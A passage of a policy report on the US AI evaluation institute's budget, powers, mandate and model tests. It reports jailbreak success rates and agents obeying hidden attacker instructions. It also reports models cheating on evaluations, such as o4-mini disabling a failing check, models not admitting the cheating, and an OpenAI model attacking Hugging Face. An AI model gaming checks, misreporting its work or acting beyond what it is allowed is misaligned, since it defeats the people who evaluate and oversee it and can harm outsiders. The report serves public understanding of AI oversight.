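The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models. The tests would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it contains Chinese propaganda or hidden "backdoors" that let an outsider manipulate it. This version would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The White House's request for $28 million is close to this version, but it was prepared before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

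The $84 million version would pay for testing more models, more often, and for all of the assigned work. The largest item, at $24.6 million, is developing evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million would go to monitoring the field and running the tests, $10.2 million to sharing results and working on international standards, and $3.5 million to bringing AI experts into government. Most of the remaining $32 million would cover leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing.

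IFP wants a bigger institute and signed the April letter, so it isn't neutral, but it publishes its assumptions and readers can dispute them. It budgets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million in the $84 million version. That seems modest for an office that would continuously test the leading models, because evaluators often have to try many setups before they find out what a model can do. But other agencies may pay for some of the work, since IFP expects the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security to help design tests that require expertise in weapons.

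Obernolte's figure of nearly $100 million is less precise. At the July hearing, he said he believed the institute would need that much "when the dust settles". The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology official, agreed at the hearing that the institute could benefit from more resources. The fiscal 2027 request would not cover even half of Obernolte's figure.

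### How many people work there

NIST's budget presentation doesn't give the institute's headcount, but IFP's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how many people the money could support. IFP assumes each employee costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. It adds 10 percent for further overhead, then 10 percent of that subtotal for contracts and 8 percent for computing, which brings the total to about $454,000 a person.

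| Annual budget | People it could support |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 |
| $15 million | 33 |
| $28 million | 62 |
| $84 million | 185 |

These figures are estimates rather than counts of actual employees. IFP assumes the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. An institute that spent less on computing could also employ more people. Still, an office with $10 million almost certainly has dozens of paid staff at most.

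*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the institute was expanding to carry out seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan. With 22 to 33 people, it would have only one or two for each task. In December 2025 NIST announced that it was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in cybersecurity, biosecurity and structural biology to work with the institute, which has offices in San Francisco and Washington.

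NIST offered three ways to work with the US institute: ordinary federal jobs, guest research positions and collaborations through nonprofits. Guests and partners may do much of the work without appearing on the institute's payroll. IFP lists other ways to borrow people, such as temporary assignments from outside the federal government and staff lent by other agencies without reimbursement, but considers them too piecemeal to sustain even its limited version. When borrowed experts leave, the office can also lose what it has learned about testing a particular model.

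The institute has had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. ABC News reported in November 2026 that people had left and that it had no permanent director. Kratsios told the July hearing that it is hard to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested bringing in talented people for temporary "tours of duty". IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, though NIST has special authority to pay senior researchers more.

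Low staffing is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than a low budget. But Congress and the White House can raise salaries, and the House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

### The comparison with Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work, so it is a useful comparison. According to ABC News, the US institute's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, close to IFP's figure for the cost of a fully equipped American institute.

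| | Fiscal 2026 ($10 million) | Fiscal 2027 request ($28 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of NIST's whole budget | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Share of NIST's budget without local projects | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Size relative to UK AISI's budget | 13% | 35% |

The institute's share of NIST's budget rises partly because the White House proposed cuts to the rest of the agency. If NIST's budget, excluding local projects, stayed at its fiscal 2026 level, $28 million would be 2.4 percent of it.

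The gap with Britain is wider after adjusting for the size of the two governments. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This is hard to reconcile with ABC News's figure of $80 million for Britain. The US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, so the American equivalent would be about $330 million. IFP may have used a larger British total or a narrower definition of the American budget. On either calculation, the United States spends a small fraction of what Britain does as a share of government spending.

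A poorer country with fewer leading AI companies pays for an institute eight times as large, so the low American budget reflects a choice about priorities rather than a lack of money. The comparison is weaker evidence about the US government as a whole, which also has national laboratories and large intelligence agencies that can study AI. After the release of Claude Mythos, the White House set up a task force drawn from several agencies.

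### Why CnAISDA has no comparable budget

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues discussed a formal secretariat for CnAISDA only as something it might create later. Without one, CnAISDA probably had no staff of its own, since its leading figures already had jobs elsewhere. It is unclear whether it has since acquired its own staff or money.

Adding up the budgets of CnAISDA's eight members would give an enormous but nearly meaningless total, because it would include spending on much besides AI safety, such as history teaching at Peking University, CCID's services to the semiconductor and military industries, and the building of AI models at BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The members kept their separate identities when they joined, so CnAISDA's founding need not have shifted any money toward safety. Counting their budgets as CnAISDA's would be like counting the budgets of the 200 or so partners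 in the US institute's consortium as the institute's own.

A fairer count would include only the people at those eight institutions who work on severe risks from frontier AI, and would show how many of them were hired because of CnAISDA. This would require careful sorting, because the members' safety tests range from dangerous chemistry to answers that might damage China's national image. State grants to Chinese laboratories for AI safety research would be a good measure of national effort, but the right comparison is with American research grants, not the US institute's $10 million.

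CnAISDA has no visible budget, so founding it probably cost Chinese leaders very little and is a weak costly signal of commitment. This isn't evidence that they are unconcerned, since a network of existing institutions can be useful without much money of its own. The American institute's budget is not large enough to make the US government's signal much stronger. But US officials have to propose a figure for the institute every year and Congress has to act on it, which gives outsiders a public record of how much each was willing to spend.

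## What can the US institute require of AI companies?

The US institute can't legally require anything of AI companies. It can't demand access to a model, license one or stop a release, and a bigger budget would not change that. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Congress has never passed a law that sets out the institute's duties, and its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator either.

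ABC News contrasts the AI institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that carmakers must meet. The standards the AI institute helps write are voluntary, and it tests unreleased models only when their developers agree.

### The testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Meta and Nvidia also develop frontier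 models, but neither is among the five companies that the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists as having agreements.

Once a company has signed an agreement, it gives the institute's staff access to a new model, ideally before release. The staff test it and can call on specialists from across the government through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force formed in November 2024. The newest agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, although the institute's mandate is to lead unclassified tests. The staff can then recommend changes, and the company decides whether to make them. The public may never learn what the tests found, because the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for disclosure.

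Microsoft went a little further than granting access, promising to work with government scientists on tests for unexpected behavior and to develop shared datasets and procedures for evaluating its models. Unexpected behavior is closer to loss of control than most of what is in the institute's mandate.

A company that declines to sign an agreement with the institute breaks no law and faces no penalty. The institute can still test the company's model once it is public, as it did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to delay the release. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

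The government gave up almost nothing in the agreements, so they are weak evidence of commitment. They are better evidence that the institute's staff are competent, since five rival companies were willing to show them unreleased products. However, companies have other reasons to want the government's goodwill.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was too dangerous to release publicly. Trump eventually responded with an executive order. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

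The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies sixty days to set up a testing system. The agencies build classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

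| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified tests, set the threshold and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST) |
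| Decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defense officials |

The order does not name the institute. NIST's director helps decide how the tests work but is not guaranteed a role in deciding which models are covered, even though the Asia Society says the institute has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government.

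The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that resisted being shut down, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Biden order that Trump rescinded was broader, and the Congressional Research Service describes the change as a shift from AI safety to AI security.

Testing before release is voluntary under the executive order, which states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft would have asked developers to allow up to ninety days for testing before public release. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the final order asks for thirty.

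Another objection, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch its errors. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would give NIST a public role in the system without giving it power over companies.

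### What has come of the order

The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, staff from a larger group of companies, including Nvidia, reviewed the finished framework with the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

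The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The official said the White House didn't have to publicize the framework just because it was unclassified. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute has its own agreement with Microsoft.

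This secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the order is working, because outsiders cannot tell which models the government has tested under it or whether any developer has refused. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the institute has a role in testing models before deployment, but not how large that role is. The institute's staff probably do some of the technical work, since few other civil servants know how and the order provided no new money to hire more people.

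On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a separate accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories included leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and create board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

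### What a law would add

The bill the House science committee approved on June 25 would write the institute into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, so a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it by announcement. That would not by itself oblige companies to cooperate with the institute. Roll Call mentions no such obligation in the bill, and several measures the committee approved alongside it are explicitly voluntary, including a program to track AI vulnerabilities.

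The Congressional Research Service described a more ambitious bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in July as a discussion draft that would outline rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. It is probably the draft that Roll Call attributes to Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would give the institute a legal basis, add frontier safety provisions and override many state AI laws. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier AI, so such a bill could leave companies with more or fewer obligations, depending on which state laws it displaced.

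Neither measure has become law, and the committee's bill does not appear to have reached a full House vote. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Both parties backed the bill in committee, so the delay is more likely due to the unsettled funding level than to opposition to the institute.

A few other bills would create real powers. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also mentions a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which it describes as early attempts to let a president temporarily restrict a model while keeping that power in check. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, wants any such restriction to be open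 to challenge in court.

A president could not lawfully create a licensing system for AI models without authority from Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump would have needed either an existing statute, which the June order doesn't invoke, or a new one, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him otherwise. The order therefore uses the word "voluntary" partly out of legal necessity, not purely out of indifference. The legal limit is a weaker excuse for the administration as a whole, which could have asked Congress for the power.

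A statute might also protect the institute less than Lewis's findings on insulated agencies suggest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how independent federal agencies can be. It cites *Slaughter*, a case about the president's firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, and *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress can still give an institute duties, money and legal powers, but it may not be able to stop the president from replacing the official who uses them.

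### Binding powers elsewhere in Washington

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, the version for the public, forcing the company to withdraw both. According to the Asia Society, the department barred "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5 because it feared that foreign adversaries and others might get around the model's safeguards. The ban cut off Americans as well, probably because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

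The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which are legally binding. The Commerce Secretary oversees the institute, which can test a model but has no power to stop it. The Secretary also oversees the export-control system, which has that power but was not built for testing. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" that exists across the whole government. The gap also appears at the Treasury. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, its contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

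Officials soon got a similar result by asking. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this limited release. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI added that it did not want this to become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

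Critics on the left and right call this de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a license. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use unwritten rules to favor allies, for example by giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election.

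The word "licensing" describes the practical effect better than the legal position. No statute requires a developer to wait for approval, and OpenAI could have refused. But refusing would have been a considerable risk, because the government had just forced a competitor's model off the market.

Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. These are the government's longest-running classified tests of AI models, and they are unrelated to export controls. The NNSA and Anthropic have also built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear conversations, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model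 Forum.

These tests began four months before Anthropic signed its agreement with the US institute. They show that the government had expertise in one severe risk before the institute had any formal access to unreleased models. But they are not evidence that the NNSA can block a release, and the joint work on classifiers suggests that the NNSA, like the institute, relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

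### Does a powerless institute mean an unconcerned government?

The US government can stop a dangerous model even though the institute cannot, so the institute's lack of power is weak evidence that the government is unconcerned.

The United States had export controls long before frontier models existed, so having them is not evidence of concern about AI either. Using them on a leading American company's product is much stronger evidence, because it put the administration's own goals at risk. RANE warned that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which this administration says it most wants to avoid.

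Anthropic is a difficult test case because the administration was already in a dispute with it. The Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. An official who didn't care about cyberattacks might still have wanted to restrict Anthropic's models, so the worked example's caution about governments that want a blocking power for other reasons applies here.

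Officials' request that OpenAI hold back its newest model is harder to explain as a grudge, because the administration had no comparable public quarrel with the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting nine days before the model's limited release. Together, the two cases are fairly good evidence that by June 2026 senior officials believed frontier models could do serious harm through hacking.

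These actions are much weaker evidence of concern about other frontier risks. The June order measures cyber capabilities, and the ban on Fable 5 was about who might misuse it. Officials could have taken both steps without believing that people could lose control of an AI system. The NNSA's tests show attention to nuclear misuse, but they started under Biden, so they are better evidence of his administration's priorities than of Trump's.

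These powers also do not bind anyone in the government. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 and cleared it within two weeks, without publishing a standard that outsiders could hold them to next time. The government could commit itself by publishing the rules for its reviews, even if the tests had to stay secret, and by requiring a decision whenever the institute's staff found a serious danger. The administration has instead kept the freedom to choose which models to act on.

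## What changed when "safety" left the US institute's name?

The US government can restrict a dangerous model without the institute's help, but someone has to identify the dangerous models. The institute's mandate defines where its staff should look. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rewrote that mandate when he renamed the institute in June 2025, and the second renaming, in autumn 2026, barely changed his text.

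### The mandates, clause by clause

The US AI Safety Institute set out its founding mission in a strategic vision in May 2024. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the AI Safety Institute would advance "the science, practice, and adoption of AI safety across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. NIST based the mission on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science.

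Lutnick's version has six clauses, which appear in full in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| Subject | US AISI mission, 2024 | CAISI mandate, 2025, kept for CAISSI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Measure and improve the security of AI systems; help industry write voluntary standards |
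| Testing | The whole "spectrum of risks" | Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Rivals' abilities | No separate mention | Assess US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
| Rivals' products | No separate mention | Look for security flaws, "malign foreign influence", backdoors and other covert behavior |
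| Other US agencies | No separate mention, though the institute set up the TRAINS task force | Develop and run tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign governments | No separate mention, though the institute convened its foreign counterparts | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure US dominance of international standards |

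In the current text, NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" and changed both mentions of its Information Technology Laboratory in Lutnick's version to "NIST staff." The six clauses are otherwise the same.

The renamed institute kept its voluntary agreements and its testing of whether AI models can help with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It no longer names individual rights or public safety as concerns. Most of what it added concerns other countries' models, market share and laws.

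Lutnick presented the change as a release from regulation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the US AI Safety Institute had never had the power to limit anyone. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, found the two promises somewhat contradictory.

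### Where loss of control stands

Neither the founding mission statement nor the later mandates mention loss of control. The founding statement was broad enough to cover it, and the current text could also cover it because its examples of demonstrable risks follow "such as".

But misuse is easier to classify as "demonstrable" than loss of control. An evaluator can show that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it. Loss of control may depend on behavior that a model shows only outside a test, and evaluators want to avoid a full demonstration. It has become easier to demonstrate, though. One of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Staff at the US institute could now reasonably call this risk demonstrable, but nothing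 in their mandate obliges them to study it.

The clause on backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it applies only to adversaries' systems. The general testing clause would have to cover an American model that deceived its users.

By March 2026 the institute was describing its priorities in even more commercial terms. NIST (2026), a presentation to an advisory committee, lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment so that others adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Harm to the public isn't on the list, but later slides cover tests for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, so the list understates what the staff were doing.

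### How the institute tested American models in 2024

In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on October 22. They published the findings four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent that could take actions as well as answer questions. The evaluators' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual machine and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit.

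The tests covered four subjects:

- **Hacking.** The model solved 32.5 percent of the American institute's 40 challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. On British challenges at "apprentice" level it solved 36 percent, against 29 percent.
- **Biology.** It did worse than human experts on most multiple-choice research questions. With software tools, it did better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.
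- **AI development.** Asked to improve other machine-learning models, it achieved on average 57 percent of the best human improvement. The best comparison model achieved 48 percent.
- **Safeguards.** Both institutes tried "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and usually succeeded.

The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) shows how weak the model's safeguards were. British staff reused an attack they had written for the previous version, and the model complied with 77.8 percent of a set of harmful requests on the first try and 97.8 percent within five tries.

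In a long disclaimer in the same report, the institutes warned that the results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", because they had tuned their agent software for Claude and had not adjusted for the models' different prices. They also declined to say whether the model was safe to release.

A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 45 percent of the same 40 hacking challenges when it had ten attempts at each, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts. The institute's national security work therefore began under Biden, before the name change.

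The AI development tests are also relevant to loss of control, because a model that can improve other models might speed up progress beyond what people can check. CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models include software engineering, but none of their listed benchmarks measures the ability to improve other models.

### The turn to Chinese models

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

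| Question | DeepSeek | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How many software engineering and cyber tasks does the best model solve? | Its best model trailed | Over 20 percent more |
| What does similar performance cost? | Its best model was the more expensive | 35 percent less |
| How often does an agent obey an attacker's hidden instructions? | 12 times as often | The baseline |
| How often does a common jailbreak work on openly malicious requests? | 94 percent | 8 percent |
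| How many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives does the model repeat? | Four times as many | The baseline |

The evaluators also counted downloads of DeepSeek models, which had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A year earlier, the institute had told readers not to use its figures to rank products.

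More assessments followed. A halt to publication in 2026 limits the record, but the pattern is clear.

| Published | Model and developer | What the evaluators measured |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic (with UK AISI) | Biology, cyber, AI development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1, OpenAI (with UK AISI) | Biology, cyber, AI development |
| September 2025 | Three models, DeepSeek | Abilities, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
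| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Abilities, censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | Abilities, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Abilities, security, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (with UK AISI) | Cyber abilities, safeguards |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are all Chinese companies. CAISI does not appear to have published a separate assessment of any American model, although it uses American models for comparison in every case.

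### GLM-5.2 and how to measure a lag

Much of the 2026 work estimates how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. CAISI (2026) explains the method, which comes from school examinations, in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so it is one half when ability equals difficulty. Statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then look up when an American model first reached the same ability as the Chinese model.

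CAISI scales models' ability scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek lagged by eight months, compared with about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to publish.

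CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) focuses more on danger. Z.ai had released the model's weights, so anyone could download it. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, level overall with an American model from six months earlier and in hacking with one from four months earlier. The ExploitBench test scores models on turning 41 real, known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

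GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without openly malicious wording. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, in marked contrast to DeepSeek's models a year earlier. CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether.

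### Danger or market rivalry?

A model's price and download count measure commercial success, as does the growth in Z.ai's market value from $7 billion to $65 billion, which CAISI reported as background to GLM-5.2. Hijacking, jailbreaking and attack-building tests measure danger. The censorship tests are harder to classify, since a model that repeats party narratives can mislead people but is not a severe risk in the way a biological weapon is.

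The 2025 report drew angry criticism from software developers who work with open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. NIST's summary doesn't report finding any of these, and a model can be easy for a third party to hijack even if its developer planted nothing in it, so the objection applies better to Lutnick's rhetoric than to the test results.

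A better criticism is that some of the ratios sound worse than the underlying rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates behind "four times as many" narratives as 12 percent in Chinese and 5 percent in English for DeepSeek, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In English, which most American users would use, DeepSeek's rate is about double. The claim about cost is also narrow. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI sells at a low price.

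The comparison of safeguards is also somewhat uneven. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers without added filters, while the American models came with whatever filters their developers add for the public. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. Its choice is defensible, because a criminal who downloads the weights gets no filters either.

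CAISI's later reports address some of the suspicion. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes it harder to choose only those on which a Chinese model does badly. Two of the nine benchmarks were not fully public, so developers could not easily have trained on them, though outsiders can't fully check them. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out a faulty setup. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

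The institute has also published results that don't help American companies. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53 percent. An office that wanted only to promote American products could have left that result out.

The joint test with Britain is further evidence that concern about danger is part of the motive. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies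 to small, poorly protected companies. This information is useful before the weights are public, and Britain has no national AI champion on the scale of America's to protect from Moonshot.

The individual tests are therefore mostly real measurements of risk, and they became more careful between 2025 and 2026. Rivalry shows in which models CAISI chooses to report on. By CAISI's own figures, the models best at hacking are American. If it chose which models to report on publicly by danger alone, it would publish at least as much about Mythos as about GLM-5.2.

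Confidentiality explains only part of this silence. CAISI promises to share results with companies in confidence, but its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were already in force when it published the 2024 tests. CAISI's harsher public treatment of foreign models suggests that part of its motive is to help domestic industry.

### Cheating models and chemistry questions

American models fare worse in some of the institute's less publicized research. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, described how models cheat in agent evaluations by exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how it works. CAISI built an AI tool to search old transcripts for examples, and people checked the successful cases.

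CAISI describes how GPT-5 used the internet to find the answers to hacking challenges. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially written request, but flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it disabled the check.

| Benchmark | Cheating that worked | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
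| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming the automatic grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacking known flaws) | Crashing the server by another route | 4.8% |

Every model that CAISI names as having cheated successfully is American. This doesn't mean Chinese models are less prone to cheating. CAISI ran some models more often than others, more capable models may be better at finding loopholes, and failed attempts were much more common across all the models.

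This research comes closer to loss of control than anything else the institute has published, since it concerns systems that pursue a goal in ways their users didn't want. But CAISI presents it as a measurement problem. In the study's *Background*, CAISI sets aside whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules. It calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of instructions "a separate and important issue" but doesn't discuss it further.

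Britain's institute took up that issue in 2026. CyberScoop reports that every model UK AISI tested for cheating attempted it, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. UK AISI concluded that developers would probably need robust monitoring to detect such behavior. The US institute had studied the same behavior and mainly advised evaluators to write better tests. Its narrower framing may reflect its mandate more than its scientists' views, since accurate measurement is an uncontroversial subject at NIST.

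DualChem, a chemistry benchmark published in October 2026, is closer to the founding idea of testing for misuse. Scale AI built it with the institute under a partnership that began in February 2025 and has outlasted both renamings. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry. DualChem's 600 realistic questions have answers that could be used for good or harm, and the researchers wanted to measure how much a model helps novices.

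Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

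### From a safety network to a measurement network

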